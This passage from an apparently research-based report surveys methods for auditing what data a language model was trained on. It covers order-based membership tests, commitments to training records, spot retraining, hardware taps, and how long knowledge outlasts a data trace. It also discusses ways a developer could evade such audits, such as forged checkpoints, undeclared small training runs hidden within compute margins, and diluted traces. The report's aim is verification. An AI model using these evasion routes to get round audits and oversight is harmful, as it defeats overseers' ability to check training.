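Choi and colleagues say a practical check is almost certain not to detect false entries about only a few documents. They therefore don't claim to detect the use of a single copyrighted work, or the few examples needed to plant a hidden behaviour. A modest addition confined to a few segments could also go undetected. The procedure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training text and the developer can't commit to that text beforehand.

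### Reading the order of training from the finished model

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs the order of the training data but no checkpoints. The test relies on the finished model giving, on average, slightly higher probability to texts from later in training than to earlier ones.

Potts shows the pattern for groups of texts from five points in one training run. At update 80,000, the model's loss was lowest on texts from around update 75,000 and rose for those from 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000, in that order. It was highest on texts from update 100,000, which the model had not seen yet. A model trained on the same texts in another order showed no such ranking.

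For single texts, the relationship is very noisy. The researchers take a text's log-likelihood under the tested model, subtract its log-likelihood under a reference model, and compare the result with the text's position in training. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which for n texts without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Suppose the scores of five texts, listed in order of training, rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 from lowest to highest. These ranks differ from the texts' positions in training by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The squares of the differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the scores rise in exactly the order of training, and 0 means no relationship. The real correlations were between about 0.001 and 0.1.

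Even such small correlations can be conclusive, because the developer shuffled the data. If the tested model has nothing to do with this training run, the actual order is just one of many random orders that could have come up. The auditor can reshuffle the positions many times and recompute ρ each time. The share of random orders that give at least as strong a correlation as the actual order is an exact p-value, whatever the texts are about. In practice, the researchers calculate the p-value from the known distribution of ρ.

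The test therefore avoids the worst problem of collection tests, which is finding non-members that match the members. Every text it uses is declared training data, and whether a text came early or late depends only on the shuffle.

What it needs instead is a large sample. Under random shuffling, ρ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ requires a result 5.61 standard deviations above zero, so n = (5.61/ρ)²:

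| Correlation | Sequences for p = 10⁻⁸ | Tokens, at 64 per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 3,100 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | about 315,000 | 20 million |
| 0.001 | about 31.5 million | 2 billion |

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, against the order of the original models' training data. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Fine-tuning had badly damaged the three Pythia versions with the weakest results, raising their loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6.

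The order of the first pass over the data was also still detectable after further pretraining in two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters. They had trained on another 544 billion and 2.3 trillion tokens, and the p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴, respectively. If the sequences had 64 tokens, as in most of the tests, those p-values imply correlations of only about 0.006 and 0.002.

The correlation doesn't contradict Bordt and colleagues' estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training, because it could come entirely from differences among later texts. It also doesn't show that single documents or small collections remain detectable after so much training, because the test used a million or more sequences.

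### Using the order test on a declared record

Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test to prove that one model descends from another, such as when a company uses an open model in breach of its licence. Using it to check a developer's declared data order is an inference from their results, but one case they found shows how it could work. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training, says that duplicates were removed from its training data. The test found no evidence that the model's likelihoods were related to the order of that dataset (p = 0.91) but very strong evidence that they were related to the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰), so the documentation was almost certainly wrong.

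For an audit, the developer would have to commit to a random data order before training. An order written down afterwards is weak evidence, because the developer could have fitted it to the finished model. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who don't want to reveal their data could disclose part of the order, such as the positions of the Wikipedia articles.

A strong result would then support the claim that the developer used the declared texts in roughly the declared order, but it would not show whether the developer also used other texts. A weak result would not prove the record false, since the learning-rate schedule can flatten the difference between early and late data, as it did in OLMo 2's mid-training. If a developer uses different kinds of data in different stages, the auditor has to test each stage separately, because the order is random only within a stage.

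The same test can check whether two checkpoints come from the same training run. In Pythia's checkpoint at update 140,000, the test could still detect the order of the data used before update 70,000, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶ from 40,000 sequences. But the test won't reliably reveal that a developer trained a model on another model's outputs. Potts reports that pilot experiments found a signal only with enormous amounts of such text.

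### False and incomplete records

A developer could invent checkpoints, join parts of two runs, or leave out a run. The record may also have gaps because nobody saved a checkpoint at the right time.

Choi and colleagues tested two of these forgeries. In one, they made fake checkpoints by blending an early set of weights with the final set. The loss on held-out texts fell smoothly, as it would in real training, but the memorisation scores did not peak where they should have. In the other, they switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data declared for the earlier part of training.

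The training record is harder to falsify later if the developer commits to the dataset in advance. The developer publishes a single hash that covers the whole dataset, usually the top of a Merkle tree, in which each hash is computed from the two below it. They can later prove that a document belongs to that dataset by revealing only the hashes along its branch, about 30 for a billion documents. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also has the developer share the seed that selects each batch, so a verifier can work out which documents should have come next.

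A commitment shows that nobody changed the record later, but the record may have been false from the start. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a chain of hashes linking the data to the final weights, but acknowledges that checking the chain does not prove that the developer trained the model correctly.

Spot retraining addresses that gap. If an auditor checks a random share q of the updates, and k of them are false, the chance of missing all the false ones is

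(1 − q)ᵏ.

An auditor who checks 1% of updates would miss a single false update 99% of the time, 100 false updates 37% of the time, and 500 less than 1% of the time. The developer must not know in advance which updates the auditor will pick. If retraining from one checkpoint to the next would take too much compute, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun the chosen segment and save more checkpoints along the way. The auditor could then repeat the procedure on the shorter segments between them.

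An older approach, described in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), finds the point of disagreement without comparing every step. The auditor repeats the whole training run, then does a binary search over the stored hashes, halving the disputed range with each comparison. About 20 comparisons are enough for a million steps, but repeating the whole run isn't feasible for frontier models.

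None of this reveals a run that the developer never declared. Compute accounting is meant to rule out such runs by adding up the verified uses of a data centre's chips and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the figures may not match even for an honest operator. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

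That margin could hide a large amount of training. The 100 million tokens of barred protocols in the earlier example would take only about 0.001% of the computation of a 10-trillion-token run. Compute accounting can therefore help rule out a second large model, but not a short period of extra training on a small dataset. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds a rule that any model a data centre runs on a large scale must have a declared training history. An undeclared model would then be of limited value to its developer.

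### What exists so far

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most complete working system for checking training data, tested on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At every update, the system records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's internal state and the batch of data, and adds them to a signed chain. It then replays a random 1% of the updates to check whether the declared data produce the recorded changes.

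In their largest run, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. When they swapped, added or removed training text, the system almost always detected changes large enough, by the standards of earlier research, to affect a model's behaviour. The statistical test by Choi and colleagues mostly missed the added text, as its designers had predicted.

With the record, an auditor can also check whether the exact text of a barred document appears anywhere in the fingerprinted data, however faint the document's trace in the finished model. An exact search would miss a reworded copy, whereas a statistical trace can partly carry over to another version of the text.

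The system depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. That assumption may be good enough for a scientific leaderboard, one of the uses they propose, but a government is unlikely to accept it from a rival. Their theoretical version replaces the assumption with cryptographic proof but is slower.

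Proposals for use between states try to avoid relying on either side's software. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes a design based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents. The developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the model's design, then publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices installed by the auditor separately record the traffic between the machines, because otherwise the developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a calculation that never took place. The auditor later picks steps at random, and the developer must prove that the committed data and weights produce both the hashes and the recorded traffic.

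Nobody has built this yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time. They cite an earlier estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost by about 500,000, so their own estimate depends on solving problems they list as open. Their design leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. Many frontier models use both. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype zero-knowledge proofs of training.

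Simpler hardware is closer to use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that an auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. In a research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), Cankaya estimates the upfront cost at less than 0.01% of the data centre's. Recording the much heavier traffic inside the data centre is harder.

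These hashes would make it difficult for the developer to bring in a barred dataset and later deny having received it. The auditor would still need to rerun some of the work to show what the developer did with the dataset.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines such devices with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has tested another way to prevent undeclared training. Experiments in its *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026) showed that limiting the data rate between groups of chips can block training while still letting the chips run finished models.

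Methods for checking how a data centre runs finished models will probably be ready before methods for checking how it trains them. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* (2026), one participant recommends starting with the former and relying on audits of finished models until training can be verified. An auditor checking compliance with rules about training data would then have to rely on whatever traces of the data remain in the finished model.

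## Does what the model learned outlast the trace of the data?

Developers choose training data for the abilities it gives a model, and the trace that an auditor looks for is a by-product. If the ability and the trace fade together, a developer who trains a model on barred documents and then puts it through a lot of further training may pass an audit but gains nothing from the documents. If the ability lasts longer than the trace, the developer keeps the gain, and a clean audit is poor evidence of what the model can do.

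The answer depends on what the model learned. If a model scores higher on a test because it was trained on the test's questions, that gain disappears along with the trace. When the training data states a fact in many different wordings, the model's knowledge of it depends less on any one document, and some of this knowledge may fade more slowly.

### When the gain is tied to the exact text

Bordt and colleagues tracked a simple trace as their small model lost its advantage on repeated benchmark questions: the difference in loss between those questions and unseen ones. After 2.5 billion tokens of further training, this gap had shrunk considerably, but the model still answered the repeated questions more accurately than the unseen ones. The loss gap was narrower still by the time the accuracy advantage was gone.

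So the benefit did not outlast the trace, and it was mostly limited to the test items the models had seen. Wei and colleagues compared Hubble models trained on some of a benchmark's test items with clean models, using items from the same benchmark that neither had seen. The contaminated models were mostly no better. They did slightly better on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and worse on WinoGrande, in which the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

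WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs with a small difference that reverses the answer, and the researchers had inserted only one sentence from each pair. The contaminated models did worse on the other sentence than on completely unseen ones, probably because they repeated the memorised answer. Changing the format also hurt accuracy. When the models had seen items as multiple-choice questions and then had to fill in a blank, they did worse the more copies they had seen.

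On ELLie, a benchmark that tests whether a model understands sentences with words left out, clean models scored almost zero, while contaminated models scored above 50% even on items that the researchers had never inserted into the training data. These higher scores may not reflect real learning, because many ELLie items share their first sentence and the contaminated models had already seen part of those items.

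A developer who trains on a test gets a better score on that test and little else. This is weaker evidence about training on a large collection of scientific papers, which explain their subject at length and from many angles.

### When the model learns the fact

Wei and colleagues also trained two Hubble models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on reworded biographies. In the main models' training data, an invented biography that appeared 64 times had the same wording each time. In the data for these two models, every copy was a different paraphrase with the same facts.

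The researchers then tested whether the models could supply a missing detail, such as the person's university. Given the rest of the original biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose the right detail from a list 100% of the time, and the one trained on paraphrases did so 89% of the time. Given only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better than the exact-copy model, at least for biographies with many copies. The smaller paraphrase model could not generate the details, so this may depend on model size.

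The larger paraphrase model could answer questions about the people in the biographies, but an auditor who scored the original biographies would be testing it on wording it had never trained on. Wei and colleagues didn't run membership tests on the paraphrase models, so we don't know how much fainter the trace was. They also trained the models on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and both models scored at chance on the original questions. But the clean 8-billion-parameter model trained on as much text scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so the paraphrases had little existing ability to build on.

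A model can also memorise wording without being able to use it. The Hubble models memorised chat logs between invented characters, but did little better than chance at picking a user's character description from ten options. The best result in the reverse task, picking the username that fitted a description, was 34%, for chats with 64 copies. The models could also reproduce a person's random ID number after the full biography, but not after the name alone.

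In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) found that the conditions that favour memorising text may differ from those that favour learning facts. They fine-tuned open models on documents about invented events, in formats such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. The models became better at answering questions about the events when these documents made up 5% of the training text, but seemed only to memorise the wording when the documents made up half or all of it. The models also learned less from terse lists of the facts than from varied documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the documents' style.

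Repetition makes a document much easier to identify, but these results give a developer who wants a usable ability a reason to train on many different documents about a subject instead of many copies of a few. Each document then leaves a weaker trace, but a collection test has more documents to pool.

### Which fades faster?

The closest measurement in pretraining is in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024). The researchers resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented people, places and events. Some passages appeared ten times in the same wording, 100 updates apart, and others appeared in ten different wordings. The researchers then tracked the probability the models assigned to a short phrase at the end of three kinds of test sentence: an exact sentence from the passage, a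 paraphrase of one, and a sentence that combined information from several.

They measured how much of the peak gain in log-likelihood remained. The retained share fell in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

share lost between updates t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂/t₁).

A larger a means faster forgetting. For the 7-billion-parameter model, resumed after 500 billion tokens, the values were:

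| Test sentence | Same wording ten times | Ten wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combined information | 0.20 | 0.15 |

With logarithms to base 10, an *a* of 0.25 means that every tenfold increase in updates removes another quarter of the peak gain. The gain on an exact sentence would run out after about 10,000 updates, and the gain on combined information, with an *a* of 0.20, after about 100,000. These lifetimes are guesses because the experiment lasted only about 2,000 updates, but they show that a small difference in *a* could matter a great deal in a long training run.

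Reworded facts therefore faded about as fast as the original text. Combined information usually lasted longer, but it had also gained the least initially. The pattern was similar at two other stages of training, except that in the latest one, with varied wordings, combined information faded slightly faster than exact sentences.

Chang and colleagues also suggest that a model retains a fact only if the fact comes up again before the gain from earlier exposure fades. Later permitted texts can repeat widely known facts, even after the trace of a barred document has gone, but not facts found only in the barred documents. The knowledge most likely to outlast the trace is therefore knowledge the developer could have got lawfully, which makes hiding the data less worthwhile. This argument may not hold for general skills learned from barred data.

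No experiment appears to have tracked both a membership signal and the ability to answer new questions as they faded during pretraining. Bordt and colleagues tested the model only on questions it had trained on, and Chang and colleagues ran no membership test. There also seems to be no long-run evidence on how well a model retains knowledge of a whole field. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined an open model after 30 billion tokens of further training, partly in Danish. The share of its outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from its original training corpus fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. But that result measures copied wording rather than knowledge, and a third of the new training mixture came from the old corpus.

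The missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could insert randomly chosen documents midway through pretraining. At each later checkpoint, they could run a membership test on the documents and ask the model new questions about their contents.

### Ability can disappear first

Later work on fine-tuning has found that the trace of the data can outlast the ability the model learned from it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, twenty invented facts, one after another. They trained one version on a repeated statement of each fact and another on 24 varied examples per fact. At the end, the first version correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, and the second answered 46%.

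In a separate test, the model learned one fact and then ten more. Its recall of the first fact depended on how it was trained on the later ten. It answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly when the later facts were taught as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they were taught through varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

In 54 cases across three runs, the version trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, but a median of 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-likelihood remained. An auditor could still have had a signal to look for after the model could no longer answer the questions, although they would need similar statements that were not used in training to rule out a general rise in log-likelihood.

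A model can also regain an ability it has lost. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new ones whose answers overlapped with only some of the old answers. The model quickly lost the ability to recall old facts whose answers didn't overlap. As training continued on the new biographies alone, much of that ability returned, then slowly declined.

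Suppose the model has to name a person's home town. It gives the right answer, Oslo, an invented score of 5, other towns from the old biographies at most 2, and towns from the new biographies at most 1. Fine-tuning then adds 6 to the score of every new town, so the model answers with one of them, which now scores 7. Oslo still has the highest score among the old towns, and reversing the shift would make it the model's answer again.

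The reversal happens because the model rescales its internal numbers to a fixed overall size before the output step, so a large shift shared by all facts shrinks the details that distinguish one fact from another. The shift helps at first, while the details for the new people are still wrong. Once the model has learned those details, the shift interferes with them, and training reduces it. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts build up and cause the slow decline that follows.

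When Palit and colleagues removed the shared shift from the model's internal numbers, the sudden loss no longer occurred. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update also restored old facts. A test of ability at one checkpoint can therefore miss knowledge that is still in the weights. The shift would probably also hide part of a membership signal, because it makes the old answers less likely.

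### What a model lacks when it never had the data

Experiments with filtered training data show how much a model's abilities depend on particular documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to such threats but harmless in itself.

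The filtered models scored at about chance when the researchers had them rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their other abilities did not suffer. The effect of the filtering lasted through 10,000 updates of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject.

The 305 million tokens are about three times as much text as the 50,000 barred protocols in the earlier example. If that much text at the very end of training cannot make up for a missing subject, a much smaller dataset early in training is unlikely to. But a developer who breaks a narrow rule would usually have trained lawfully on the rest of the subject, and a small dataset may add more to a model that already has that background.

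A filter that removes more than 8% of all documents also removes a lot of ordinary biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective attempt at Anthropic to filter out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing the flagged documents reduced the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so about two thirds of the above-chance score remained. Adding a second classifier to the filter slightly raised the score.

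Some of the knowledge that remains after filtering comes from fragments in permitted documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving their knowledge of biology. They removed either whole documents or only the medical tokens within them, and calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, removing documents was equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of about 30, and removing tokens by a factor of more than 7,000.

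A developer can leave out every barred document and still train a model that has some of the barred knowledge, because documents on other subjects may contain it. For example, an article on growing vegetables in water may mention *E. coli*, and a document filter would normally keep the article. Rathi and Radford also point to GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

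### Judging a model by what it can do

If the trace is too faint to test, an auditor might test the model's abilities instead and treat unexpected knowledge as evidence that it was trained on barred data. This is difficult because a model trained on filtered data can also score above chance. Anthropic's filtered model did so by 5.8 points, so an auditor who expected a compliant model to score no better than chance would have wrongly accused its developer.

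The auditor needs to know what a compliant model would score. Suppose they knew that it would score exactly 30.8%, and that a model trained on the barred documents would score 33.7%. A test with a 5% significance level and 80% power would need about 1,600 independent questions to tell them apart. In practice, the auditor has to estimate the compliant model's score, which depends on its size, the amount of training and the permitted data, and an error of three points would be as large as the effect being tested for.

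Test scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so they left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. A model may also infer a fact from other information, as the clean Hubble models did when they guessed some people's nationalities from their names.

An assistant that can search the web may find an answer it was never trained on. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data performed well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A test of what a model was trained on has to rule out such help.

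A low score doesn't clear the developer either, because a model can fail questions about facts that are still in its weights.

Correct answers to questions about details found only in the suspect documents would be stronger evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote questions from their invented documents and, for their multiple-choice tests, kept only those that a strong model could not answer without seeing the source. An auditor could filter questions the same way, using several models known not to have trained on the documents. This would work best for a private collection with unusual details, and much less well for published science, where other papers repeat the main findings. Even then, a correct answer would show only that the information reached the model, perhaps through a permitted summary.

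If the rule is meant to stop models from having a dangerous ability, where that ability came from matters less. A rule that limited the ability directly would let the auditor test for it without proving which documents it came from. Such a rule would also apply to a developer who used only permitted data, while a ban on certain training data would not.
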